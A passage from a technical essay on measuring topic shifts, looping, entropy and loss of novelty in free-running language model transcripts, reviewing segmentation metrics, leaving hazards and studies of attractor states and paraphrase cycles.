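Pk penalizes extra boundaries less than missing ones. In simulations by Pevzner and Hearst, removing about half of the true boundaries gave a Pk of about 0.245, while adding a false boundary to about half of the segments gave about 0.12. WindowDiff was about 0.24 in both cases, so it is better for studying shift rates, which extra boundaries distort as much as missing ones. Either score should be compared with that of a trivial segmentation. In tests by Choi and colleagues, TextTiling averaged a Pk of 0.620, which is worse than the 0.5 or so expected from drawing no boundaries.

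### How big is a topic?

A transcript that goes from lighthouse lamps to lighthouse lenses and then to railway timetables can correctly be said to have either one shift or two, depending on whether lamps and lenses count as separate topics. In the collections Choi and colleagues used, the median topic length ranged from 12.9 sentences in chaptered YouTube videos to 241 in research meetings.

People also differ when they follow the same instructions. Schmidt and colleagues classed readers as coarse if they marked fewer than 17 shifts and granular if they marked more than 26, although part of that spread must come from differences between the conversations. Two readers of the same conversation shared on average 0.293 of all the marks either had made, counting marks within five turns of each other as shared. That tolerance is generous. By a rough calculation, two people who each placed 20 marks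 at random in a conversation of average length (357 turns) would score between 0.25 and 0.3. Schmidt and colleagues take their result as meaningful agreement, but the drop in similarity at the marks is better evidence that readers were responding to something in the text.

Hearst found more agreement among seven readers of twelve magazine articles, who could place topic boundaries only between paragraphs. The readers' agreement with the group's decision averaged 0.647 on kappa, a measure that corrects for chance. TextTiling scored 0.46 or 0.47, depending on the cutoff.

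Coen (2025), in *When F1 Fails*, argues that this choice of grain largely determines the results of published comparisons. Changing the threshold for a boundary altered the scores more than switching to a different method. Coen also compared TextTiling with evenly spaced boundaries on the everyday conversations that Lee and colleagues used. When Coen gave the spacing method the right number of boundaries and allowed errors of one turn, it scored 0.633 and TextTiling scored 0.628. Topics in these conversations last fewer than four turns on average, so most positions are within one turn of a true boundary. With exact matching, TextTiling scored 0.434 and even spacing scored 0.276.

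Coen recommends two further measures that help distinguish a finer grain from error. Purity is high if each software segment comes mostly from one human segment, and coverage is high if each human segment falls mostly within one software segment. High purity with low coverage suggests the software has cut the same topics into smaller pieces, although purity tends to rise with any extra boundary. For free-running transcripts, it makes sense to choose a grain before looking at the results, apply it to every run and repeat the count at a coarser and a finer setting. If one model changes topic more often than another at only one of these settings, the difference may come from how the models organise their subtopics.

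### Announcements, slides and changes of style

Some topic shifts are announced with a phrase such as "Let's turn to something else", while others are so gradual that no single turn marks the change. TextTiling handles gradual change badly, as Hearst acknowledges, because the similarity curve then has a long flat stretch instead of a valley. In a free-running transcript, the distance between adjacent turns could stay small while the text moves from lighthouses to railway timetables over ten turns. Comparing each turn with the one ten turns earlier would reveal the shift but not exactly when it happened, so it is more accurate to record the shift as an interval with a beginning and an end.

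An announcement can also come without a change of content. One of Hearst's articles has a paragraph that begins "For the last two centuries, astronomers have studied". Five of seven readers marked a new topic there, but the paragraph continues the previous discussion, and the similarity curve barely dips. A language model's output could likewise include a stock announcement of a new direction and then continue with the same content. We should therefore record announcements and changes of content separately. The case for disengagement would be stronger if the two regularly occurred together.

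A change of style can look like a change of subject. TextTiling did poorly on a chatty article about office politics, partly, according to Hearst, because the spoken quotations use different words from the surrounding prose. Similarly, if a model switches from an essay about bees to a dialogue about bees, the embedding may move a long way. One remedy is to have a language model restate each turn as plain claims before computing distances. The change of style is still worth recording because, on Elpidorou's account, a bored agent may rework its activity instead of leaving it.

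### Rates, dwell times and returns

With the shifts located, four simple measures describe how a run moves between topics:

shift rate = number of shifts / (number of turns − 1)

dwell time = number of turns spent on a topic before leaving it

return rate = number of shifts to a topic visited earlier / number of shifts

topic entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of turns spent on topic i

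The return rate is the share of shifts that go back to an earlier topic, and it distinguishes looping from exploration. The topic sequence ABAB has three shifts, two of them returns, so its return rate is 2/3, while ABCD has a return rate of 0. The rate also depends on the number of topic labels. With only nine clusters, every shift is a return once the run has visited all nine.

Shift rate is the easiest measure to report, but it is easy to misread because it doesn't show how long each topic lasts. A 50-turn run with five topics of ten turns each has four shifts, and so does a 50-turn run with topics of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 turns.

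| Measure | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift rate | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Mean length of a topic | 10 turns | 10 turns |
| Median length of a topic | 10 turns | 3 turns |
| Topic entropy | 2.32 bits | 1.09 bits |

The second run covers four subjects briefly and then stays on a fifth for the rest of the transcript, but neither the shift rate nor the mean reflects this. Entropy distinguishes the two runs but ignores order, so it would be the same if the 40-turn topic had come first.

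*Towards Effective Long Conversation Generation with Dynamic Topic Tracking and Recommendation* (Ashby, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) reports that its dialogue system had a 5% to 8% probability of changing topic throughout a conversation. If that probability applied equally at every turn, topics would last 12.5 to 20 turns on average. But a steady rate over the course of a conversation doesn't show whether a topic becomes more likely to end the longer it lasts. If every topic lasted exactly 15 turns, but topics started at different points in different conversations, the rate averaged across conversations would also be steady.

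### 1,655 conversations between strangers

Fischer and Ram (2024), in *Personality Differences Drive Conversational Dynamics*, applied some of these measures to 1,655 video calls from the collection that Schmidt and colleagues used. In each call, two strangers talked for at least 25 minutes about whatever they liked, which makes the calls a human counterpart to two copies of a model talking without a task.

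Fischer and Ram computed an embedding of 768 numbers for every turn and projected the embeddings onto a two-dimensional map. They then sampled ten turns from each conversation, found nine clusters among them, and assigned every turn to one of these clusters. Some clusters had a recognisable theme, such as school and work, but others were catch-alls, including one whose typical words were "dog", "mask", "vote" and "hair". A pair who moved from talking about their pets to talking about an election could therefore stay in the same cluster, and the method would miss the shift.

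Pairs who differed more in openness to experience had slightly higher topic entropy, by 0.03 for each point of difference on a five-point scale, compared with a standard deviation of 0.39 between conversations. This could easily be chance, because the p-value was 0.04 and the analysis included four other personality differences. The similarity of successive turns fell more steeply in pairs who differed more in extraversion. The clearest result was that mood improved more in conversations with higher entropy, by 0.43 points on a nine-point scale for each unit of entropy.

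But the reported entropies don't fit the method. Nine clusters allow at most log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, while Fischer and Ram report a mean of 7.88 and a minimum of 6.47. An entropy of 7.88 bits corresponds to about 235 equally common categories, which is closer to the number of turns in a conversation than the number of topics. The calculation may have measured something like conversation length, in which case the result about mood could mean that people who exchange more turns enjoy the conversation more. Until someone recomputes the entropies, the study is more useful as a template for tracing conversations than as evidence that topic variety improves mood.

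### The leaving hazard

To find out whether topics wear out, we need the chance of leaving at each age. Statisticians call this kind of quantity a hazard. The leaving hazard at turn k is the chance that a topic ends at turn k, given that it has lasted until then:

h(k) = number of topics that end at turn k / number of topics that last at least k turns

We count the last topic in a run differently because the run may have ended before the model left that topic. If the run stops at turn 40 of a topic, we know that the model stayed through the first 39 opportunities to leave, but not what it would have done next. The topic therefore counts in the denominator only for turns 1 to 39.

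If a model drifts without memory, its chance of leaving a topic at each turn (the hazard) stays the same however long the topic has lasted. With a 10% chance of leaving at every turn, topics last ten turns on average, but about half end within seven turns and 1.5% last longer than 40. A mixture of brief and very long topics is therefore not evidence of changing interest. A hazard that rises as a topic continues is consistent with the subject being used up. The run with topics of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 turns has a hazard of 1/5, 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2 over the first four turns and zero afterwards, but each of these figures is based on at most five topics. Estimating a usable hazard curve takes many runs, and its margin of error should be calculated from the variation between runs, because topics within a run influence each other.

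The software that finds the boundaries can itself create a rise in the hazard. Coen's selection rule requires at least three messages between boundaries, and Hearst's algorithm has a similar minimum. No topic can then end in its first two turns, so the hazard starts at zero and jumps up even if the model is drifting. False boundaries scattered at random raise the hazard at every age, which makes a real rise look shallower.

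A mixture of rich and thin topics can also hide a rise in the hazard. Suppose half of all topics are thin, with a hazard of 0.30 at the first turn, and half are rich, with a hazard of 0.05. Both hazards increase by 0.01 every turn.

| Turn | Hazard, thin topics | Hazard, rich topics | Share of surviving topics that are thin | Hazard, all topics together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 50% | 0.175 |
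| 5 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 22% | 0.146 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 5% | 0.153 |

The chance of leaving a rich topic nearly triples, but the combined hazard falls slightly and then levels off, because thin topics end early and mostly rich ones remain. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence of drift. A rising curve is more informative, since a mixture of topics with flat hazards can only produce a flat or falling curve. Topic age still has to be separated from position in the run, because a growing context may change how readily a model switches topics.

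Age is also only a proxy for exhaustion, since one topic may be used up after three turns and another after thirty. If a model leaves topics because they have stopped producing new material, recent novelty should be at a similar level each time it leaves one, whatever the topic's age. The hazard should therefore depend on both the topic's age and the novelty of the last few turns, scored against everything earlier in the run.

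## What can entropy over time show?

The scores so far compare parts of a finished text. We can also use the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next tokens, which show how predictable the text was at each step. Entropy summarizes the probabilities at each step as a single number, which we can plot over a run. The plot should look different for a run that loops and a run that changes topic, but entropy also changes for reasons unrelated to either.

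### Three quantities with one name

Token entropy measures how uncertain a model is about its next token. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) gives the standard definition, which looks like this with base-2 logarithms:

token entropy = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary

Here p(v) is the probability of token v, given everything in the context window. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If their probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it is about 0.24 bits. Many papers use natural logarithms and report entropy in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

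Surprisal describes the one token that actually appears:

surprisal = −log₂ p(token that appears)

In the second example, the likely token has a surprisal of 0.04 bits and each unlikely one has 6.64 bits. Their probability-weighted average is again 0.24 bits, so token entropy is the expected surprisal before the token appears. Surprisal can differ systematically from entropy when the model did not write the text, or when the sampling settings changed the probabilities.

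Word-use entropy applies the formula for topic entropy, from the previous section, to how often each word occurs in a finished text. Authors don't name the different kinds of entropy consistently. *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026) uses "token entropy" for the entropy of token frequencies in a finished text, and warns that this is not the model's predictive entropy.

To see the difference, suppose a run repeats one sentence of eight different words a hundred times.

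| Quantity | What the probabilities describe | Value for the repeated sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Which token comes next | Falls towards 0 |
| Word-use entropy | How often each word occurs | 3 bits after every repetition |
| Topic entropy | How the turns divide among topics | 0 bits |

Only token entropy falls as the loop continues. We can roughly predict the curve for each of the five patterns from the first section, and identify what else could produce the same curve.

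| Pattern | Expected token entropy | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained engagement | Fairly steady | Topic shifts spread evenly over the run |
| Drift | Small rises at irregular intervals | Rare names or changes of format |
| Looping | Falls towards zero | Reciting a memorised text |
| Switching after a subject is used up | Falls during a topic, rises at the shift | Topics that become easier to predict as details accumulate |
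| Withdrawal | Low, with short turns | Ordinary polite formulas |

### How repetition reinforces itself

The prediction for looping has the best support. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) took 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia, books and randomly generated tokens. They repeated each sentence 100 times and fed the result to a 750-million-parameter model. The second time a sentence appeared, more than 90% of its tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The average token probability kept rising with further repetitions until it levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect. It was stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with, as a model's own sentences tend to be.

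Random sentences showed a weaker effect in that experiment, but in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) they too reached a probability close to one. Token entropy must then be low. If one token has a probability of 0.99, the entropy is at most about 0.25 bits, even with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

In both studies, the researchers wrote the repetitions into the context themselves. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) instead measured the effect while a model generated its own text. The effect was strong when the software always chose the most probable token and weaker with random sampling.

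Text can also loop while entropy stays low and flat. In an experiment in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (2026), the software held entropy at a fixed level during generation, and the text still collapsed into repetition whenever that level was below a critical value. A loop that repeats its ideas in different words, like the OLMo farewells, should also lower entropy less than exact repetition does, because the next word remains uncertain.

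### Curves that move without a loop

Token entropy can rise or fall over a run that neither loops nor changes topic. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) had base models, which have not been trained further as assistants, continue Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' average entropy rose as they generated text. When the same models scored the human originals, average surprisal stayed level or fell slightly. Cao and colleagues attribute the rise to errors that accumulate when a model occasionally picks a rare token, which makes the context less familiar and the next error more likely. On Wikipedia passages and stories, entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones.

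Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, instead found a roughly flat entropy curve for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. They used only 20 continuations per setting, while Cao and colleagues averaged 5,000, so they could easily have missed a modest rise. At a lower temperature, which makes unlikely tokens even rarer, entropy fell over the course of the text.

Human writing can also become more predictable as it goes on. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports that models predict English text better the more of the preceding text they have seen. The gains continue past 1,000 tokens and in some cases show no sign of levelling off. The later pages of a good essay depend on the earlier ones, so we would expect entropy to fall gently during sustained engagement as well as in the early stages of a loop.

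Post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, lowers the whole entropy curve. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B on its own chat replies and on ordinary web text. Median entropy was 0.02 nats (0.03 bits) on the replies and 1.74 nats (2.5 bits) on the web text. If half of all tokens are already below 0.03 bits, a loop can barely lower the median. The mean, or the share of tokens above one bit, would be more sensitive to loops.

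In their experiments, the same text also had lower entropy when it was formatted as the assistant's turn than as the user's. This complicates scoring runs with two copies of one model, because each copy sees its own messages as the assistant's and its partner's as the user's. If we score the whole transcript from one side, the curve will jump up and down with every change of speaker, so it's better to score each message from the side of the copy that wrote it.

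### What happens at a topic shift?

A new topic should raise entropy because the earlier text gives less help in predicting it. Research on human language shows that this depends on whether the scoring model can see the earlier text. Genzel and Charniak, in *Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (2002), split a word's entropy into two parts:

entropy in context = entropy given only the current sentence − information from earlier sentences

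Genzel and Charniak proposed that the left side stays roughly constant throughout a text, a principle known as entropy rate constancy. Earlier sentences supply more information as the text goes on, so the first term on the right must also grow to keep the left side constant. They tested this on newspaper articles with three ways of estimating entropy. In all three, later sentences tended to be harder to predict when scored without their context.

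Suppose words average 9 bits each when scored using only their own sentence, and earlier sentences lower that average by 3 bits, to 6. At a topic shift, earlier sentences might lower it by only 1 bit. To keep the in-context average at 6 bits, the writer would have to begin the new topic with an easier sentence, one that averages 7 bits per word when scored alone. Under constancy, the average should therefore dip at topic shifts if we score sentences without context, and stay the same if we score them with it. If the writer doesn't compensate, the in-context average rises to 8 bits, which is the local rise we expected.

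Xu and Reitter (2016), in *Entropy Converges Between Dialogue Participants*, looked for a drop in entropy at the start of new topics in 1,126 American telephone calls and 1,346 British conversations. They located topic boundaries with TextTiling and scored each sentence on its own, using a simple model that predicts each word from the two before it. Entropy did drop when a topic began, then rose as the topic continued.

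However, the speaker who introduced the topic started with high entropy, the other started with low entropy, and the two converged. Xu and Reitter identified the introducer as whoever spoke the first turn of more than five words after a topic boundary. This rule favours long sentences, which have higher entropy anyway. After they corrected for sentence length, the introducer's entropy no longer fell significantly, but the other speaker's still rose. Separate curves for two copies of a model would also show a pattern that a combined curve could hide.

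A flat entropy curve is not a safe standard for normal writing, because researchers still dispute whether entropy is constant in human text. *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (2023) repeated the test with neural language models and found no clear evidence that it is, whereas Cao and colleagues read their nearly level curves as support for constancy.

The closest evidence for language models comes from replies whose first words were written by experimenters. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave a post-trained model a prompt such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", then began its answer with "Haggis is". Over roughly the next 300 tokens, entropy was higher than when the prompt itself asked about haggis. This happened in all eight subject areas they tested, including sports, philosophers and inventions. In the base model, the effect was reversed.

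In that result, someone else imposed the subject, and a model may assign a much higher probability to a subject it chooses itself. When Asvin G. and Lindsey sampled 50 free answers to each of the eight open prompts, the post-trained model's answers clustered on far fewer subjects than the base model's. (They call this spread "semantic entropy". It describes the subjects a model might choose next, whereas topic entropy describes those a run has already covered.) A model that habitually goes from lighthouses to bees could do so with hardly any rise in entropy.

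Entropy would rise at a topic shift under both drift and switching. The turns before the shift are more informative, because entropy should regularly fall there only under switching. To support switching, the fall would have to be steeper than in topics of the same age that the model stays on.

### Timescales of meaning

We can also follow measures other than entropy through a transcript. *The Dynamics of Human and AI-Generated Language* (Chang, Çatal and colleagues, 2026) analysed how long a pattern of meaning persists in speech. The study used autobiographical recordings by 17 people, synthetic-voice readings of the same texts, and 20 self-introductions written by GPT-4 and read by a synthetic voice.

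They turned each recording into two series. One measures how specific the words are, using WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree from general to specific. The other is the cosine similarity between successive 100-second windows, each starting ten seconds after the last. For both, they calculated the autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and a copy of itself shifted by some lag. Their main measure, ACW-0, is the lag at which the autocorrelation first reaches zero. A longer ACW-0 means the series stays similar to its recent past for longer.

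Chang and colleagues then shuffled the words, their durations or both, 200 times per recording. The original windows differed significantly from the shuffled ones in every comparison, but the direction varied. In the similarity series, shuffling the words, alone or with their durations, tended to shorten the window in the human recordings and lengthen it in both synthetic sets. Shuffling only the durations had much smaller effects in the opposite directions. The test therefore detects that order matters, but does not yet show consistently how it affects the window.

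The clearest pattern, which appeared in all three sets of recordings, was that stretches with longer windows in the specificity series contained more general words. But the relationship disappeared when Chang and colleagues gave every word in the human recordings the same duration. Written transcripts have no spoken timing, so this finding can't be assumed to hold for free-running text. The method can still be used on transcripts if it measures time in turns instead of seconds and compares the results with those for the same turns in shuffled order.

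ACW-0 alone would be a poor detector of loops. In a run that alternates between a general topic and a specific one, the autocorrelation of the specificity series is negative at a lag of one turn and strongly positive at two. It therefore first crosses zero as early as it would in random text, and the loop is visible only in the later peak. The similarity between neighbouring turns is even less useful. It is constant in our miniature transcripts AAAA and ABAB, so its autocorrelation is undefined.

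*Scale-Dependent Semantic Dynamics Revealed by Allan Deviation* (2026) takes a related approach, adding up the distances between successive sentences to form a single signal. This signal preserves the order of the steps but not their location, so, like adjacent distance, it misses returns to earlier topics.

### Entropy between two turns

Convergence entropy uses the formula for yet another purpose, to measure how closely the words of one turn match those of another. For each token in turn x, the software finds the token in turn y with the most similar embedding. It converts the distance between them into a probability P, which is close to 1 for a near-perfect match, and calculates

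convergence entropy = −Σ P log P, summed over the tokens of turn x

*Large Language Model Discourse Dynamics* (Chaiyakul, Rosen and Dale, 2025) measured entropy in simulated conversations by two older models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Each model produced 90 conversations, in which two speakers debated, explained or tried to agree on one of 30 topics, such as whether golf is a sport. The average entropy per token was almost identical for the two models, at 0.2834 and 0.2827.

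Chaiyakul and colleagues found differences between tasks when they plotted entropy against the distance between turns. In Gemini's debates, turns matched less the further apart they were. When the task was to agree, each speaker's words matched the partner's most closely at distances of about 5 and 15 lines. A classifier given only a summary of these curves identified the task in 63% of Gemini's conversations and 48% of GPT-4o mini's, compared with 33% by chance. The curves therefore contain information that the average loses, but they were tested only on conversations with an assigned task and five replies per speaker.

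The formula could also score a turn on an entirely new subject as low as a near copy, because −P log P is near zero both when P is close to 1 and when P is close to 0. With natural logarithms, a token with a near-perfect match (P = 0.99) and a token with practically no match (P = 0.0015) both contribute about 0.01. Reporting the average matching distance alongside the entropy would expose such cases.

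### When the probabilities are hidden

Convergence entropy needs only the text, which is an advantage because the companies behind closed models may not release token probabilities. Another way to work from text alone is to look for earlier copies of each passage. *No Model Required* (2026) estimates entropy from the length of such matches, where long matches indicate repetition and short ones novelty. Genzel and Charniak used a similar estimate, searching a separate collection of text:

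entropy per word ≈ log₂(number of words searched) / length of the longest match

In a history of 4,096 words, a longest match of two words gives an entropy estimate of 6 bits per word, and a match of 24 words gives 0.5 bits. Like compression, this method does not detect paraphrase.

Researchers can also have an open model score the closed model's text, but the result then measures how predictable the text is to the scorer. Asvin G. and Lindsey ran five post-trained models on answers to the same 20 prompts, and every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If we used one of these models to score all five, its own runs would look more predictable than the rest even if they were equally varied. The base version of Llama showed no such bias toward text from its post-trained version, so base models are better scorers. Using two scorers from different families would be a further check.

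Low entropy can have several explanations, even when the probabilities are exact. A model may assign high probability to its next token because it is doing a calculation it does reliably, copying its last turn, or producing a stock farewell. A novelty score can distinguish the calculation from the copying, but it can't show whether a stock farewell ends a satisfying exchange or is an attempt to leave a dull one.

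Averages per token can also rise when a model withdraws into short replies, even as total surprisal falls. A fluent 300-token turn at 0.1 bits per token has a total surprisal of 30 bits, while a two-token "Done." at 3 bits per token has a total of only 6 bits. A plot of entropy over time therefore needs to show turn length and total surprisal as well.

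## Do transcripts lose novelty when no new input arrives?

When models run on their own output, the text often stops introducing new content early on, even if it never repeats itself word for word. How much novelty is lost is harder to say and depends on the measure. The most detailed evidence comes from Kong and colleagues, who followed groups of three model instances for 1,000 rounds.

### Three copies in an infinite space

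The system prompt gave each instance a name and told it that it existed "in an infinite space with no constraints or rules". It could take any action, alone or with the others. In every round, the three instances wrote in random order, with a limit of 200 tokens per message. A separate model, the referee, judged whether each message addressed the other instances. If so, the software passed it on and each recipient wrote one reaction. The instances never saw the referee's judgements.

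The experiment used five models, with three runs each: GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4. A ten-round block contains about 70 messages on average.

Vocabulary kept growing throughout. By round 500, the average run had used 3,572 different words. But growth slowed from 4.74 new words per 100 in the first 200 rounds to the late rate of 0.70 mentioned earlier.

Distance from start rose quickly and then levelled off. Over the last 500 rounds it averaged 0.192 (95% confidence interval 0.165 to 0.220) and rose by 0.0011 per 100 rounds, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Kong and colleagues could partly predict the final level from the beginning of a run. They fitted a curve to the first 50 rounds, extended it to the last 50, and missed the true value by 0.060 on average. The correlation between predicted and actual levels was 0.69. All three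 runs of GPT-5.6 Terra ended further from their start than the curve predicted, so at least one model may have kept moving for longer.

Kong and colleagues call this pattern semantic collapse, meaning that a run explores an increasingly narrow range of meanings and that separate runs stay close to one another. Despite the name, the distance curve rises and then flattens. That shape alone doesn't prove that a run has settled.

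It is also unclear whether 0.192 is a small distance. Single messages on the same topic average 0.412 apart, more than twice as far, but a block's embedding summarizes about 70 messages, so differences between individual messages largely cancel out. To interpret the figure, we would need to know how far apart blocks of the same size are when they discuss unrelated subjects. Reddit discussions moved further from their starting points than model transcripts did, but that comparison used single messages and short windows of text.

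Other results suggest that most runs did settle. Kong and colleagues sorted each model's blocks into clusters of similar meaning. Phi-4's blocks, for example, formed two clusters, one about clarifying tasks and structuring responses, the other about feedback, learning and implementation. Runs tended to stay in one cluster for long stretches. Some switched clusters, at different points in different runs, and others never did.

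### How much variety disappeared?

To find out whether the late text is less varied than the early text, Kong and colleagues used several other measures.

| Measure | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Vendi score divided by number of items | 0.716 (first third) | 0.696 (last third) |
| Effective number of topics in a block | 2.38 (rounds 1–100) | 1.65 (rounds 901–1,000) |
| Probability of the block's main topic | 0.71 | 0.84 |
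| Change in topic mixture between adjacent blocks | 0.165 | 0.103 |

The Vendi score fell by 0.020 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.038). Each sample contained ten fragments of 16 tokens, so the effective number of distinct fragments fell from 7.16 to 6.96, a loss of less than 3%. The confidence interval corresponds to a loss of between 0.03 and 0.38 fragments.

Ten messages that all lie at the same distance from each other would score 0.44 if that distance were the same-topic average of 0.412, and 0.74 if it were the different-topic average of 0.677. The observed fall is about a fifteenth of the gap between those two scores. This comparison is rough, because short fragments probably lie further apart than whole messages do.

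The comparison may also understate the loss, because the early sample draws on the whole first third of a run, and most of the movement away from the start probably happened long before round 333. If variety shrank mainly in the first 50 rounds, much of the early sample would already come from the narrower text.

The effective number of topics fell by almost a third, a much larger change. This measure is calculated from the topic model based on word counts, which describes each block as a mixture of 20 topics. As with the Vendi score, a block divided evenly between two topics would score 2. Kong and colleagues found the fall with every number of topics they tried, from 10 to 50, and with ten random starting points for each.

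However, the topic model learned its topics from all 1,500 blocks together. If a run spends 900 rounds in much the same state, the model has many examples of that state and may assign it its own topic. It would then describe the less common early blocks as mixtures of topics, which would make them look more varied than they are. Fitting the topics to an equal number of early and late blocks would help show whether this happened.

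The last row of the table is the most relevant to boredom because the functional theory predicts more departures as a subject yields less. In these runs, average movement between topics instead fell along with the variety within blocks, as we'd expect from a system that settles. But an average over 15 runs could hide individual departures, and blocks of 70 messages are too coarse to show what happened just before a departure.

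### One model alone

Three instances in conversation might keep each other on one subject. To test this, Kong and colleagues ran single instances of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 for 200 rounds, with three runs per model. They removed mentions of other individuals from the prompt but kept the memory system. Distance from start again rose early, and then its growth slowed.

For GPT-4-mini, the average distance was almost the same as with three instances. It was 0.05 higher for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.06 to 0.07 lower for the other two models, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The plateau therefore doesn't require conversation between instances, though three runs per model are too few to rule out that conversation raises or lowers it somewhat.

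Vocabulary stayed small in the single-instance runs but kept expanding in groups, even though the range of meanings in groups did not expand. Part of this difference may come from volume, since three instances that react to each other write much more per round than one instance that receives no replies. Comparing the runs at equal word counts would show whether a partner adds new vocabulary or only more text.

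Kong and colleagues also tried changing the temperature, prompts and memory, among other interventions, and none reliably produced a wider range of coherent text. They caution that models more capable than the ten they tested may behave differently. They also tried only one or a few versions of each of their 13 kinds of intervention, so an untested version might work. They use results from information theory as analogies to explain why a closed system might run out of novelty, but don't claim that every language model must behave this way.

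### Where debates end up

If runs settle, where they settle may depend on the starting topic or the model. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, tried to separate the two by having models debate 20 contested subjects, such as zoos, school uniforms and the four-day working week, for 20 turns each. In what they call self-play, two copies of the same model took opposite sides. These debates aren't strictly free-running, because each copy had a position to defend, but no new information arrived after the opening.

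Ordinary embeddings would mostly show that debates about zoos differ from debates about school uniforms. Ko and Geiping therefore averaged the embeddings of all responses on a topic and subtracted that average from each one:

centred embedding = embedding of the response − average embedding for its topic

Suppose the average for zoos is (0.8, 0.2) and one model's response is (0.9, 0.5). For school uniforms, the average is (0.1, 0.7) and the same model's response is (0.2, 1.0). The two responses are far apart, but subtracting each topic's average turns both into (0.1, 0.3). The result shows how a response differs from others on its topic, which can include style, attitude, the assigned side, or a turn away from the topic altogether. Any shift that all models share over the 20 turns also remains, because the average covers both early and late turns.

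The self-play debates started in similar places and then moved apart by model. Their last turns, which Ko and Geiping call endpoints, tended to fall in a region typical of the model. To measure how distinct these regions are, they calculated

separation = average squared distance to the nearest other model's endpoints / spread of the model's own endpoints

The spread is the average squared distance of a model's endpoints from their centre. Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping treat a score above 1 as a sign that a model's region is separate from its neighbours.

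But this score is above 1 whenever endpoints vary at all. The average squared distance between two groups of points equals the spread of the first group, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres. Dividing this sum by the first spread gives 1 plus a term that can't be negative. Two models with identical sets of endpoints would score 2.

The distance between centres is a better test, and it can be calculated from the published figures. The squared distance between Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash is about 0.10, whereas chance variation across 20 topics would produce about 0.02 if the models did not differ. So the models seem to have different average endpoints. But Grok's own spread is 0.31, so its individual debates are scattered much more widely than the gap between the centres, and "tendency" would describe this better than "attractor".

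A second analysis also found weak grouping. Ko and Geiping used the silhouette score, which measures whether points lie closer to their own group than to the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score was 0.066 when they grouped endpoints by model, which is some evidence that the model matters. It was −0.032 when they grouped them by topic, but a low score was almost guaranteed there because the subtraction had already removed what the responses on each topic had in common. The topic score therefore doesn't show that the topic has no influence on where a debate ends.

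The pattern held in some checks. Models still moved towards different regions when both copies had the neutral role of discussant, so the assigned sides weren't responsible. Repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places, and a different embedding model produced a similar overall pattern.

Ko and Geiping also had a language model rate each turn for traits such as agreement and flattery, which gives some idea of what the regions contain. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself much more than the other models, and Grok stayed the most argumentative. Across all debates, agreement with the previous turn rose from 0.28 in the opening turns to 0.69 in the last few, on a scale from −1 to 1. This rise is a poor sign of boredom because models trained as assistants tend to be agreeable anyway, although two sides that come to agree do have less left to discuss.

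If debates lost variety in general, a model's endpoints for different topics should also move closer together. They did for GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash and Qwen 3.5, whose spread across topics fell by between 13% and 40%. For the other five models the spread grew, by 31% for GPT-4.1 nano and by 159% for Claude Opus, which had only ten turns. Six of the eight models have exactly the same spread at the first turn, which suggests that the first-turn figure measures the shared opening statements. If so, the comparison shows how the last turns differ from those openings, but gives little evidence of whether a model's own text narrowed over time.

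Pairing a model with a different model brings in some material that a copy would not, but it seems to affect where a conversation goes more than how far it moves from its start. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, the two ended on average 24% closer to each other than in self-play. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way towards its partner's usual endpoint, and Claude Haiku about a quarter. In the experiment by Kong and colleagues, groups of three different models moved no further from their start than groups of identical ones.

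### Paraphrases that alternate

Repetition is easier to study when the model has only one task. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then to paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The models tended to alternate between two versions, even though a sentence has a huge number of possible paraphrases. In one example, a US Senate procedure "serves as a safeguard" in one version, "acts as a protection" in the next, and "serves as a safeguard" again in the one after.

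To measure the cycle, Wang and colleagues used edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another and scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. They compared each version with the one two steps earlier:

periodicity = 1 − average edit distance between version i and version i − 2

Perfect alternation gives a value of 1. In English, the scores included 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. A sentence that stopped changing would also score 1, so a high score alone isn't proof of a cycle. Versions two steps apart were more alike than neighbouring versions, which is the evidence for alternation.

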